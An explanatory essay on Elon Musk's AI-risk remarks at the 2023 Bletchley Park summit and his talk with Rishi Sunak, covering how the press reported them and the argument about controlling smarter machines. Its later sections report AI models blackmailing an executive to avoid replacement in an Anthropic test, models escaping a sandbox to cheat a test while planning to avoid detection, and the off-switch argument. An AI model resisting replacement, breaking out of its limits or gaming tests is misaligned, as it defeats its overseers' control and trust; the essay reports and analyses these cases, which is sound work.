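# Musk at Bletchley Park: "something that is going to be far smarter than the smartest human"

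## What Musk said at Bletchley Park and to Rishi Sunak

On 1 November 2023 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, told the British news agency PA that people now faced "something that is going to be far smarter than the smartest human". He was speaking on the first day of the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the English country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. He called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity because, he argued, humans are not stronger or faster than other creatures, only more intelligent, and they are about to lose that advantage. The next evening he repeated part of this argument in London, in a public conversation with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

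### The summit and Musk's position in 2023

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the summit, the first of its kind, to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI". The term covers the most capable general-purpose models at the time and any that surpass them. More than 100 political and business figures attended, including the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

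The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the most capable systems have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they traced the danger either to misuse or to problems of control, where a system does something people did not intend. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, but they did not commit to common rules. They did not mention human extinction or machines more intelligent than people, and Musk's remarks that day went well beyond what they had agreed.

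Musk had a stake in the industry he was warning about. Henshall (2023) recounted in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* that Musk was a founding co-chair of OpenAI alongside Altman and contributed to its original $1 billion of funding. He left in 2018, citing conflicts of interest with his work at Tesla, and grew more critical of the company afterwards. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In July he announced a competitor to OpenAI, xAI, and argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would be "pro-humanity". He told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in a conversation that LBC's *Elon Musk* (2023) covered on the morning of the summit, that he did not expect the laboratories to pause and that AI could become an existential risk if it turned "anti-human".

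### The remarks of 1 November

*Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity*, by Landi and Warren for PA, contains the best-known version of what Musk said at Bletchley Park. It quotes him calling AI "one of the biggest threats [to humans]" and saying that "for the first time" there was something that would be far smarter than the smartest human. "We're not stronger or faster than other ..." he said, and now, for the first time in human history, people faced something "far more intelligent than us".

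Musk's next sentence was about control: "It's not clear to me if we can control such a thing." The remark makes little sense without some idea that intelligence put humans in charge of other animals, or that a more intelligent machine would treat humans as humans have treated animals, but he left his listeners to infer this. He immediately softened the remark by adding that people could "aspire to guide it in a direction that's beneficial to humanity", which is a weaker aim than controlling it and does not assume that they would succeed.

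Musk ended by calling AI one of the existential risks that humanity faces, a term researchers use for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He added that it was "potentially the most pressing one", given its timescale and how fast the technology was advancing. He was ranking AI by urgency, and did not claim that it was the most likely or the worst of the existential risks. He therefore called the summit "timely" and applauded Sunak for holding it. The Irish station Nova carried a more literal transcription, which keeps the "I mean" and "you know" and gives the remarks from the "far smarter than the smartest human" line onwards in the same order. There, a "so, you know" joins that line to the comparison with other creatures, which suggests that Musk spoke the two as one thought.

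He sounded calmer when speaking to broadcasters. When Sky News asked whether he still thought AI was a threat to humanity, he answered, "It's a risk" (Sky News report, republished by Newsio, 2023). ITV News' *Elon Musk warns world to 'prepare for the worst' on AI* quotes him as calling AI "at least 80% likely to be beneficial and perhaps 20% dangerous", an estimate he described as "obviously speculative at this point". He thought it was probably wise to be a little afraid, and to hope for the best while preparing for the worst. He said the worst outcome "could be extremely bad", but he thought that was unlikely.

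Musk applied the 20% to "dangerous", which he did not define. He called the very worst outcomes improbable and gave no number for them, so the 20% is not his estimate of the odds of extinction. The estimate is consistent with what he told PA, since an unlikely event can still rank among the biggest threats if the loss would be large enough. Sunak reasoned similarly in an ITV interview that day. He said that many experts thought such a catastrophe was "not remotely going to happen", but that people had compared the possible risks with pandemics and nuclear war, and that even a small possibility of something on that scale obliged a government to act.

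### "Insight" before "oversight"

Musk hoped that the summit would produce an international consensus on what he called insight into advanced AI, and that this would lead to a "third-party referee". William James of Reuters reported that Musk described this as an independent body that could watch the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm" if it had concerns. Oversight, meaning rules, would come later. "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight," Musk said, and he admitted that he did not know what the fair rules would be.

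Under Musk's proposal, neutral outsiders would first see what happens inside the companies. People could then use that knowledge to propose policies or rules "in concert with the AI companies", as he told PA. He compared this to the teams in a game agreeing on rules that everyone should play by. He said many people in the field feared that governments would "jump the gun on rules" before knowing what to do, though he thought that unlikely. He told PA that he was not pushing for any particular policy.

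Musk's referee would be only partly like a football referee, who has a rulebook and can send a player off. It would begin with no rulebook, and its only sanction would be publicity. Since the companies would help to write the eventual rules, xAI, which had then been public for less than four months, would presumably have had a say in them. Musk still supported the general idea in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. He backed a proposal by Hassabis for a private-public regulator and suggested that rival laboratories get early access to each other's models to review them.

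### The Lancaster House talk

Musk spoke with Sunak on the evening of 2 November, after the summit had closed. The London Economic reported that the conversation lasted about 50 minutes, before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Downing Street did not broadcast it live; it went out later on X. A few hours before the conversation, Musk had posted a cartoon that, according to BreakingNews.ie (2023), appeared to suggest that the leaders at the summit cared less about safety than about developing the technology first. On stage he thanked Sunak for the summit and predicted that it would "go down in history as being very important".

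There are two long transcripts of the talk. The American magazine Skeptic published an edited one in 2024 that leaves out nearly all of the exchanges with the audience. The text accompanying Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a reposted recording, is much fuller, but it is machine-generated and full of errors, such as "magic gene" for Musk's "magic genie".

Sunak began by asking why Musk had worried about AI for a decade. Musk called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophetess of Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. He said he had watched OpenAI's language models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and that extending that trend led to AI "at a level that far exceeds human intelligence". He thought the most likely result was good, a "future of abundance" with no scarcity of goods and services. But he also compared AI to a genie that can grant every wish, and warned that "usually those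 stories don't end well", because people get what they asked for.

Asked what governments should do, Musk distinguished ordinary software from what he called digital superintelligence, a term that usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. He thought the state had a role with superintelligence because it puts the public at risk, whereas an app crashing on a phone does not. He said he dealt with regulators all the time, over cars, rockets and satellites, and disagreed with less than 1% of their rules. He agreed with some people in Silicon Valley that regulation would be annoying, but said that "having a referee is a good thing". He thought AI would most likely be a force for good on balance, but that the probability of its going bad was "not zero percent".

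At Bletchley Park Musk had spoken of neutral third parties, but at Lancaster House the next day he wanted "government to be a referee". He still asked little of government, which he said was not used to a technology whose capability grew, by his estimate, five- or tenfold a year. Even without firm rules or enforcement powers, he said, insight and the ability to raise concerns publicly would be "very powerful". Sunak replied that he hoped to do better than that. He argued that companies should not mark their own homework, and pointed to his government's new AI Safety Institute and to an agreement, reached that day, that governments would help test models before release. Musk also praised the decision to invite China, saying the objection he heard most often to any AI regulation was that China would ignore it and take the lead.

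Sunak told Musk that voters asked him about jobs more than anything else to do with AI, and he wanted to know how they should feel. Musk called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and again compared it to the smartest human, saying that people would for the first time have "something that is smarter than the smartest human". He could not say exactly when, but he said a point would come when "no job is needed". AI would be able to do everything, and people could work for personal satisfaction if they liked. He predicted a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He also returned to the genie comparison, this time to say that people with unlimited wishes would have difficulty finding meaning in life, and he called the prospect "both good and bad". Sunak, who said he believed work gives people purpose, was visibly less comfortable with it.

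Musk returned to the dangers when an audience member asked about robots. He said that a car cannot follow anyone up a flight of stairs but a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere", and asked what would happen if a software update made it less friendly. He wanted every such robot to have a hardwired local off-switch, perhaps triggered by a spoken keyword, that nobody could alter over the internet. Sunak said that someone at the summit had made the same point that day, also referring to science-fiction films. Musk ended the evening by repeating the odds he had given the broadcasters, this time as "eighty percent likely to be good and twenty percent bad", and called it an optimistic note to leave on.

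### How the two versions differ

At Lancaster House, Musk left out "far" and said "smarter than the smartest human", according to a video excerpt on Dailymotion, both long transcripts and Henshall's report. The omission matters little, because he had already told Sunak that AI would far exceed human intelligence. He also changed the tense, from saying at Bletchley Park that people already "have" something that is going to surpass them to saying in London that they "will have" it. In the machine transcript, he seems to start with the Bletchley Park wording and correct himself.

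Musk changed the purpose of the line more than its wording. On 1 November he went straight from it to doubt about control and talk of existential risk. On 2 November he used it to answer a question about employment, then went on to describe an age of abundance. In the fuller transcript neither Musk nor Sunak uses the word "existential", and Musk does not repeat that it is unclear whether people can control such a thing. He comes closest when he discusses the off-switch and when he calls an AI model "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", which people can run and test but cannot read to find out what it will do.

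Musk made the comparison with other creatures at Bletchley Park, not in his conversation with Sunak. Skeptic's transcript of the conversation does not contain it, but this is weak evidence because that transcript also omits the robots and the closing odds. Metacast's transcript is better evidence. It runs from Sunak's first question to the final thanks and does not contain the comparison either. Speed and strength do come up in a passage about sport, but there Musk compared people with machines. He said that a machine can go faster than any human, and people still enjoy racing one another. Metacast's transcript begins after Sunak's welcome and contains some mishearings, so it could be missing a passing mention, though it would be odd for Musk to make the argument during his host's welcome.

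## How the remarks were reported

Most outlets took the "smartest human" line from PA, and it reached readers in two versions that differ in wording but not in meaning. In Landi and Warren's text for the agency, Musk begins, "We have for the first time the situation where we have something". Nova, which also credits PA, has "I mean, for the first time, we have a situation where there's something". Nova's wording is probably nearer to what he said, since journalists often remove hesitations and have no reason to add them. Nova also has Musk doubting that people "can actually control such a thing", where Landi and Warren left out "actually".

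Landi and Warren's report for PA also added "[to humans]" to Musk's statement that AI was "one of the biggest threats", using the square brackets that usually mark an editor's insertion. The Scottish broadcaster STV ran their report with round brackets, which a reader could take for an aside by Musk. *Elon Musk says AI is 'one of the biggest threats to humanity'* (Heren, 2023), written for LBC, and *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* (Villegas, 2023), written for the Scottish magazine Holyrood, both put "to humanity" inside the quotation marks as Musk's words. He plainly meant humanity, but the full phrase comes from the press.

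### Who heard him say it

Outlets disagreed about whom Musk was talking to. Nordot published the looser version as part of an interview with Sky News. Sky's own report, which Newsio republished, says he told Sky only "It's a risk" and credits PA with the sentence about control. Nordot's version therefore probably combines two conversations.

In *AI* (2023), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle credited similar remarks to Reuters. This is easier to believe, because PA and Reuters both quoted Musk's hope for a referee who could "observe what leading AI companies are doing and at least sound the alarm". PA's reporters wrote that he was speaking to PA, while the Reuters report in The Star's *AI summit wants to establish a 'third party referee' to spot risks* (2023) says he was speaking to "reporters". An early version by James keeps a stumble, "if they if they have concerns", which is missing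 from The Star's copy. Two separate interviews are unlikely to have produced such close wording, so Musk was probably answering several journalists at once, at least when he talked about the referee. The "broadcasters" to whom he gave his 80/20 estimate may have been in the same group or in another, and only footage of the whole exchange would settle these questions.

Heren wrote that Musk "told attendees" something that PA's reporters say he told PA. Heren's wording makes an answer to a journalist sound like a speech to the assembled governments. Some delegates may well have heard something similar from him in person. A Bloomberg report, republished as Digitimes' *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*, quotes a diplomat as saying that Musk "held court" between seminars with people from technology companies and civil society. But another attendee said that Musk listened quietly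 during the session on losing control of AI, the subject of his best-known doubt.

### Changes to the meaning

The most serious misquotation changed the tense. Musk said that AI was "going to be" far more intelligent than people. DW quoted him as saying that it "is far more intelligent than us", and Villegas shortened the quotation to "something far more intelligent than us". Both turned a forecast into a claim about the AI of 2023, which anyone could have tested by using ChatGPT.

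DW also changed the sentence about control, reporting that Musk doubts people can control such a thing "but merely guide it" in a beneficial direction. Musk had said that people could "aspire to" guide it, which leaves open whether they would succeed. DW also has "dangers" where Musk said "threats", so someone may have translated the remarks into German and back.

Two trade publications dropped "one of" from Musk's description of AI as one of the biggest threats. The headline of Startups Magazine's *Bletchley Park outcomes* includes "AI biggest threat to humanity", and the headline of London Loves Tech's *Bletchley park outcomes* (2023) says AI "remains the biggest threat". Musk had ranked AI first only for urgency, and only "potentially". Both publications also ran a paragraph saying that the summit's "discussions" addressed the worry that AI is "far smarter than humans". This presented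 Musk's prediction as a present fact and a concern of the whole meeting, although the governments' declaration contains no such statement.

Some reports also overstated the powers of the referee Musk had asked for, who would only observe and raise the alarm. Sky's reporters wrote that he would prefer a referee "to regulate the sector", and Ednews described a body that would "control companies' work" and respond to misuse.

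Gillian Duncan's report for The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, is a milder case. It begins with Musk warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". He had spoken of an existential risk, which can include extinction, so the paraphrase is fair, though it is the most dramatic one available. Duncan quoted his remarks at length further down, including his hope of guiding AI, so her readers could judge for themselves.

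Nova caused a different confusion by opening its summit report with Musk's fear that AI might become "anti-human". He had said that to Joe Rogan, in the podcast interview that PA covered on the same day. According to LBC, which ran PA's story, Musk told Rogan that the biggest danger was people "implicitly" programming AI to seek human extinction, and he blamed a strain of environmentalism that regards humanity as a plague. Readers who take the two remarks as one will miss that he gave different reasons for concern. With Rogan he was worried about the values that programmers give AI, and at Bletchley Park about its intelligence, whatever its makers believed.

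### What the headlines picked out

Accurate reports also left very different impressions, depending on which of Musk's remarks came first. PA led with the threat to humanity, and Reuters led with his remark about a referee. ITV's headline quoted "prepare for the worst" without the "hope for the best" that came before it, and the story gave his view that AI was at least 80% likely to be beneficial only in the body. STV published both Landi and Warren's story and ITV News', so its readers could find Musk calling AI one of the biggest threats in one article and expecting a good outcome in the other. Sky quoted the calmest remark, "It's a risk", which was his reply to a blunter question than the other outlets seem to have asked.

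In the Reuters story, James wrote that the summit "wanted to establish" a referee, presumably because Musk had talked of what "we're really aiming for here". But Musk was a guest, and the declaration that governments signed that day did not propose a referee.

Coverage of the next evening's talk at Lancaster House focused on jobs. The Irish Times ran the Financial Times report as *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, and the BBC's headline was *'There will come a point when no job is needed'*. City AM's *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean...* quoted the line about the smartest human immediately before the prediction about jobs, so the line read as a remark about employment. Unusually, Taylor (2023) in Fortune put both the danger and the benefit in the opening sentence, saying that AI might wipe out humanity or might create a utopia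 where nobody needs to work.

Other reports emphasized different parts of the talk. The London Economic began with humanoid robots that can chase people anywhere, while Bloomberg's Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, began with Musk's support for regulation. The agency story in TechCentral's *Musk, Sunak chat China, killer robots and the meaning of life* (2023) opened with his welcome for China. IoT World Today's headline, *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*, was nearly the opposite of PA's from the day before. GZERO's *OK, Doomer* (2023) made the talk sound more alarming than it was by reporting that Musk had called AI the most "destructive" force in history, when his word was "disruptive".

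The headlines in The Irish Times and IoT World Today also put the talk at the summit, which had already closed. Evans's Spectator sketch, *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in*, even placed the two men "at Bletchley Park", about 50 miles from where they sat. The mistake is understandable because Sunak had announced that the summit would close with the interview. Michael Frank, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* for the Washington think tank CSIS, called the talk "ostensibly a distinct event". Ministers and officials from 28 countries attended the summit at Bletchley Park, whereas Musk made his prediction about jobs to an audience of mostly British business people.

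### The staging of the Lancaster House talk

Sky had told its readers to expect a "live chat" on X, but City AM reported that the recording was not due to appear there until 9pm. The BBC called the event "highly regulated" and reported that the only television cameras in the room were the government's, and that guests from the technology industry could ask questions but journalists could not. *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023), an eyewitness account in the New Statesman, gives the same description and adds that the organisers put the press in the back rows on one side. A news report reproduced on Audible appears to be wrong in saying that journalists asked the questions. At a press conference earlier that day, a reporter asked Sunak whether there was no livestream because he was worried about what Musk might say. Sunak replied that Musk had talked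 about AI for a long time and that he was delighted to have had him at the summit.

Musk had given Sunak some reason to worry. A few hours before they met, he posted a cartoon on X with the word "Sigh". The Irish Times described it as showing Britain, the United States, Europe and China talking about the risks of AI to humankind while each secretly thinks about developing it first. Griffin (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk mocks politicians at AI summit ahead of interview* that most of the governments at the summit had opposed stopping development and preferred rules on how it should proceed, so the joke had some basis. The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* called it a very public insult to Sunak and his summit, and noted that neither man mentioned it on stage.

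Several experts objected to the event before it took place. In PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy group We and AI, complained about the video in which Sunak announced the conversation. It showed the "10" on the door of Downing Street turning into the X logo, and she thought the government was handing "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. She also said Musk was a poor authority on safety because Tesla's self-driving technology had suffered delays and safety problems. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said a prime minister serious about policy "would have invited different people", though he conceded that the government had begun to listen to civil society. PoliticsHome had commissioned a poll in which 55% of the British public said large technology companies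 had too much influence over AI policy.

Sketch-writers, who cover British politics as theatre, were merciless afterwards, mostly towards Sunak. *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe* (O'Grady, 2023) portrayed him as a head boy who could not believe that the famous speaker he had invited to school had come. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* collected other reactions, including a Guardian sketch that portrayed Sunak as an "eager chatshow host" and Sky journalist Sam Coates's description of the talk as "one of the maddest events I've ever covered". The Spectator Australia's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023) was gentler. It described the conversation as amiable but banal, and criticised Sunak for not pursuing the problem Musk kept raising of what would drive people to learn anything once machines were more intelligent than all of them.

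That complaint has more substance than the jokes about Sunak's manner. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged the summit a success overall but criticised Sunak for letting Musk's "blithe assertions" about work and friendship go unchallenged. He also asked whether Downing Street had needed to give up so much control over the framing to get the interview. When Musk predicted on stage that AI would surpass the smartest human, Sunak did not ask him how he knew, and the journalists present could not ask questions.

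There was still a reasonable case for inviting Musk. Sunak told the BBC that Musk had invested in and developed AI, had warned about its risks for over a decade, and was only one of many chief executives at the summit. He argued that governments would have to work with the companies that build the technology. Michael Barrett of Cambridge's Judge Business School told Sky that Musk risked becoming "a bit of a sideshow" but had valuable expertise and needed to talk to the others involved. A Labour shadow minister told PoliticsHome that "you can't not engage with him", given his power in the field, and then called the planned event "sycophantic and desperate".

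These defences justify the summit better than the interview. Sky's own analysis, republished by Newsio as *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023), called Musk's presence at Bletchley Park "undoubtedly a coup" but doubted that it was wise for the prime minister to interview him. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an Oxford commentary, similarly called the summit a very good idea and the interview "silly".

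### A latecomer's interest

Some critics suspected that Musk's warnings were good for his business. According to The Irish Times, they suggested that he had signed the pause letter of March 2023 to buy time to catch up with OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he had once proposed to take control of OpenAI and left after Altman and the other founders refused. By July 2023 he had a rival company, and GZERO remarked that he had "long played it both ways".

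Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI, so a commercial interest in the company cannot explain why he started, though it might explain what he asked for. A pause on the most powerful systems would have held back the leaders and given a newcomer time to catch up. The referee he proposed at Bletchley Park is weaker evidence of self-interest because it would not have slowed anyone down, although it would have watched the "leading" companies, and xAI was not yet one of them. Barrett instead thought that Musk, who had just criticised President Biden's new AI safeguards, might be "hoping to steer the UK government" towards something he liked better.

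Musk has continued to face this charge. When his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, he argued that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, should not be trusted with a for-profit AI company. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) pointed out that he was running one himself. He lost the case, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported. That August, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026), he told staff at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, that AI was uncontrollable, and urged his own company, SpaceX, to catch up with its rivals. The cartoon he had posted in 2023 accused governments of the same behavior, talking about the danger of AI while hoping to develop it first.

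All this is a reason to be careful with Musk's advice on policy, but it has little bearing on whether machines will become smarter than people or whether that would be dangerous, since people with no stake in xAI have made the same argument.

### Quoting the line

The safest quotation is "something that is going to be far smarter than the smartest human", which appears in both of PA's versions. Musk said this to the PA news agency at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, and a writer should credit PA even when copying from an outlet that names Sky or Reuters. The comparison that follows, "we're not stronger or faster than other creatures, but we are more intelligent", is also the same in both versions. For a longer extract, Nova's transcription is better, with its hesitations kept. The words "to humans" and "to humanity" belong outside the quotation marks.

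The shorter version, without "far", needs its own attribution: Musk to Rishi Sunak, at Lancaster House on 2 November.

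## Why greater intelligence would be a threat: the argument in the line

Musk's remarks at Bletchley Park amount to a short argument, though he left parts of it out. In full, it runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster.
2. AI will be far more intelligent than any human.
3. A more intelligent being may escape the control of a less intelligent one.
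4. An AI that escaped human control might do people enormous harm.
5. Therefore AI is one of the biggest threats to humanity.

Musk explicitly stated his forecast about AI and his conclusion. He said that humans are more intelligent than other creatures, but he did not say that this is why humans dominate them. He expressed doubt that people could control AI, but he did not offer a general rule about control. He also did not explain why an uncontrolled AI would do harm. His conclusion does not follow without that step, because lack of control alone does not make something one of the biggest threats. People do not control the Moon, for example, and it is not considered one.

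### Earlier versions

The argument is much older than the summit, and two of the people who shaped it had worked at Bletchley Park during the war. One was the mathematician Alan Turing, who gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing began by questioning the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He then predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

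Turing also spoke on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, in a series by five British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) found that the speakers repeatedly assured listeners that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", though Turing was something of an exception. He said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger was remote but worth some anxiety.

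The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless drew the opposite conclusion from Musk's, and opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that Good later changed his mind, and in autobiographical notes from 1998 suspected that "survival" should have been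 "extinction".

Musk's argument requires only that machines become far more intelligent than people, whether or not this happens through Good's runaway process. This makes it closer to the opening of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom observed that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their position to cleverer brains. He argued that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people would depend on a machine superintelligence. Musk very probably knew the passage, because he recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines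 substantially more intelligent than they are.

Musk had used the comparison with other primates for years, and drew different lessons from it. In a television interview with Axios in 2018, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates they pushed them into small habitats, and that this was "one possible outcome for us". His remedy then was a brain implant that would let people merge with AI. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than humans, but humans are smarter. According to the Pennsylvania newspaper Observer-Reporter, he then asked about the arrival, in silicon, of "something vastly smarter than the smartest person", nearly the same phrase he used at Bletchley Park six months later. He told Carlson that nobody could predict what would happen, and called for government oversight because, he said, AI was a danger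 to the public. At Bletchley Park his concern shifted to whether people could control such an intelligence.

### Intelligence and human dominance

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes the usual story about why humans came to dominate. He argues that individual humans are not especially good at surviving by their own intelligence. They depend on tools, recipes and customs that built up over many generations and that no one person could have invented. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that makes it safe. They were as intelligent as the people around them but lacked their knowledge. Henrich also cites tests in which toddlers did little better than young chimpanzees at most tasks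 involving space, quantity or cause, but far better at learning from others.

If Henrich is right, a single brilliant machine without allies or inherited knowledge might be no more formidable than a lost explorer. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over the world by pure thought. It is less reassuring about the AI that companies build, which learns from an enormous part of humanity's written culture. Developers can also run many copies that share what each one learns, much as Turing imagined. Henrich's account therefore suggests that people should worry less about the cleverness of one machine than about the combined abilities of many that share their knowledge. Some difference in brains presumably also had to come before human culture, since chimpanzees have never accumulated a culture like it.

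Another objection is to Musk's phrase "for the first time". States and large companies already do things that no individual could do or even understand. No single person knows how to make every part of an airliner. In that sense people have lived for centuries with entities more capable than themselves, and have learned to restrain them with laws, elections, courts and competition.

But an organisation cannot act for long without its employees, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. It is also slow, because its members have to confer, and on a problem that one person must understand as a whole, it may do no better than its best member. An AI system would not have these limits. People have also not always managed to control organisations, and some governments have killed millions of their own citizens. The objection shows that Musk's "for the first time" is too strong, but it offers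 little reassurance about AI that is smarter than humans.

### Whether people could keep control

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the summit, rejects the inference from intelligence to danger. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, which compete for rank and mates, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. An AI did not evolve this way, so it would want to dominate only if someone built it to. Everyday life offers some support for this view, since the cleverest people seldom run countries and ministers with no scientific training direct the work of physicists.

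Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year with the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 to the robot and failure 0, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its expected value is 0.99. Disabling the switch raises that to 1, so the robot does it if there is no downside. It does so because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off, not because it fears death or desires power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence". It is the step in the argument that connects an uncontrolled AI to harm, because people also need the resources such a system would take, and might try to stop it.

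A small penalty would change the robot's choice, though. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.02, the robot can expect only 0.98 from doing so and will leave the switch alone. LeCun essentially replied that engineers would build in such safeguards and correct them as they went. The disagreement is then about whether developers can reliably give a very capable system the right penalties, including for ways of evading control that they have not thought of.

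Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that anyone yet knows how. In his Time essay *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) argued that people would not be able to turn off a much smarter AI because it would persuade them not to. He suggested modelling AI on a mother and baby instead of an employer and assistant. A baby is a rare case of a less intelligent being that gets its way with a more intelligent one, because the mother cares about it, so the rule in Musk's argument has at least one exception. Hinton hopes developers can build AI that cares about people more than about itself, which is close to Musk's hope of guiding AI without fully controlling it.

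The evidence on current systems has become more worrying since the summit. Delegates at Bletchley Park regarded the models of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled", according to CSIS. Four months before the summit, two senior researchers at OpenAI, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had written that there was no way to steer a superintelligent AI. They said the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers, would probably fail once models became more capable than their raters. They hoped to find a solution by 2027. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team.

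Hinton wrote that AI had already used blackmail to avoid being replaced. This happened in a test that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers gave models from several developers access to the emails of a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the test shows that such behavior is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

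OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 that was not staged in that way. Two of its models had hacked their way out of a "sandbox", a test environment with no direct access to the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that they did it to cheat on an internal test. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), Musk said at a conference in September that the attack had lasted a week before OpenAI noticed, and that the models' written reasoning included plans to avoid detection. He concluded that any sufficiently clever model seems to try to escape its limits. Musk competes with OpenAI, and one incident cannot support a claim about every sufficiently clever model.

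Still, the incident is awkward for LeCun's side of the argument, because the models broke out without any evident urge to dominate anyone. They behaved as if they wanted a good score, and breaking out was a way to get one. This is the coffee robot's logic in a real system, and the developer's safeguards did not prevent it. But OpenAI eventually found out, and in both accounts the models did not stop people from switching them off. Developers have trouble keeping capable models inside their limits, which makes Musk's doubt about far more capable ones reasonable but does not settle the matter.

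### "One of the biggest threats"

A threat can be among the biggest even if it will probably never happen. Musk reasoned this way in the Carlson interview. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said that AI had the potential for "civilizational destruction" and that the probability, however small one took it to be, was "not trivial". People usually compare such risks by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

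Suppose some ordinary misuse of AI has a 90% chance of causing 100,000 deaths over the coming decades, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. These numbers are invented.

| Harm | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse | 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Catastrophe, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
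| Catastrophe, if the chance is 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 8 billion | 8,000 |

If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening, its expected harm is about 90 times the ordinary harm. At one in a million, it is less than a tenth of the ordinary harm, and the two are equal at about 1 in 89,000. Nobody can measure a probability that finely for an event that has never happened, so the ranking depends on a guess. Musk's 20% does not help, because it was not an estimate of extinction. If we also count the people who would otherwise have been born later, a far smaller probability is enough to make the catastrophe worse. Critics object that this reasoning can rank almost any imaginable disaster above a real one.

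Governments also cannot decide where to spend money from expected loss alone. A programme that halved the ordinary harm in the example would save 45,000 lives on average. One that cut a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe risk by a hundredth would save 80,000, but one that cut it by a thousandth would save only 8,000. People who agree about the size of the threat can therefore disagree about priorities if they differ over whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

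### Present harms

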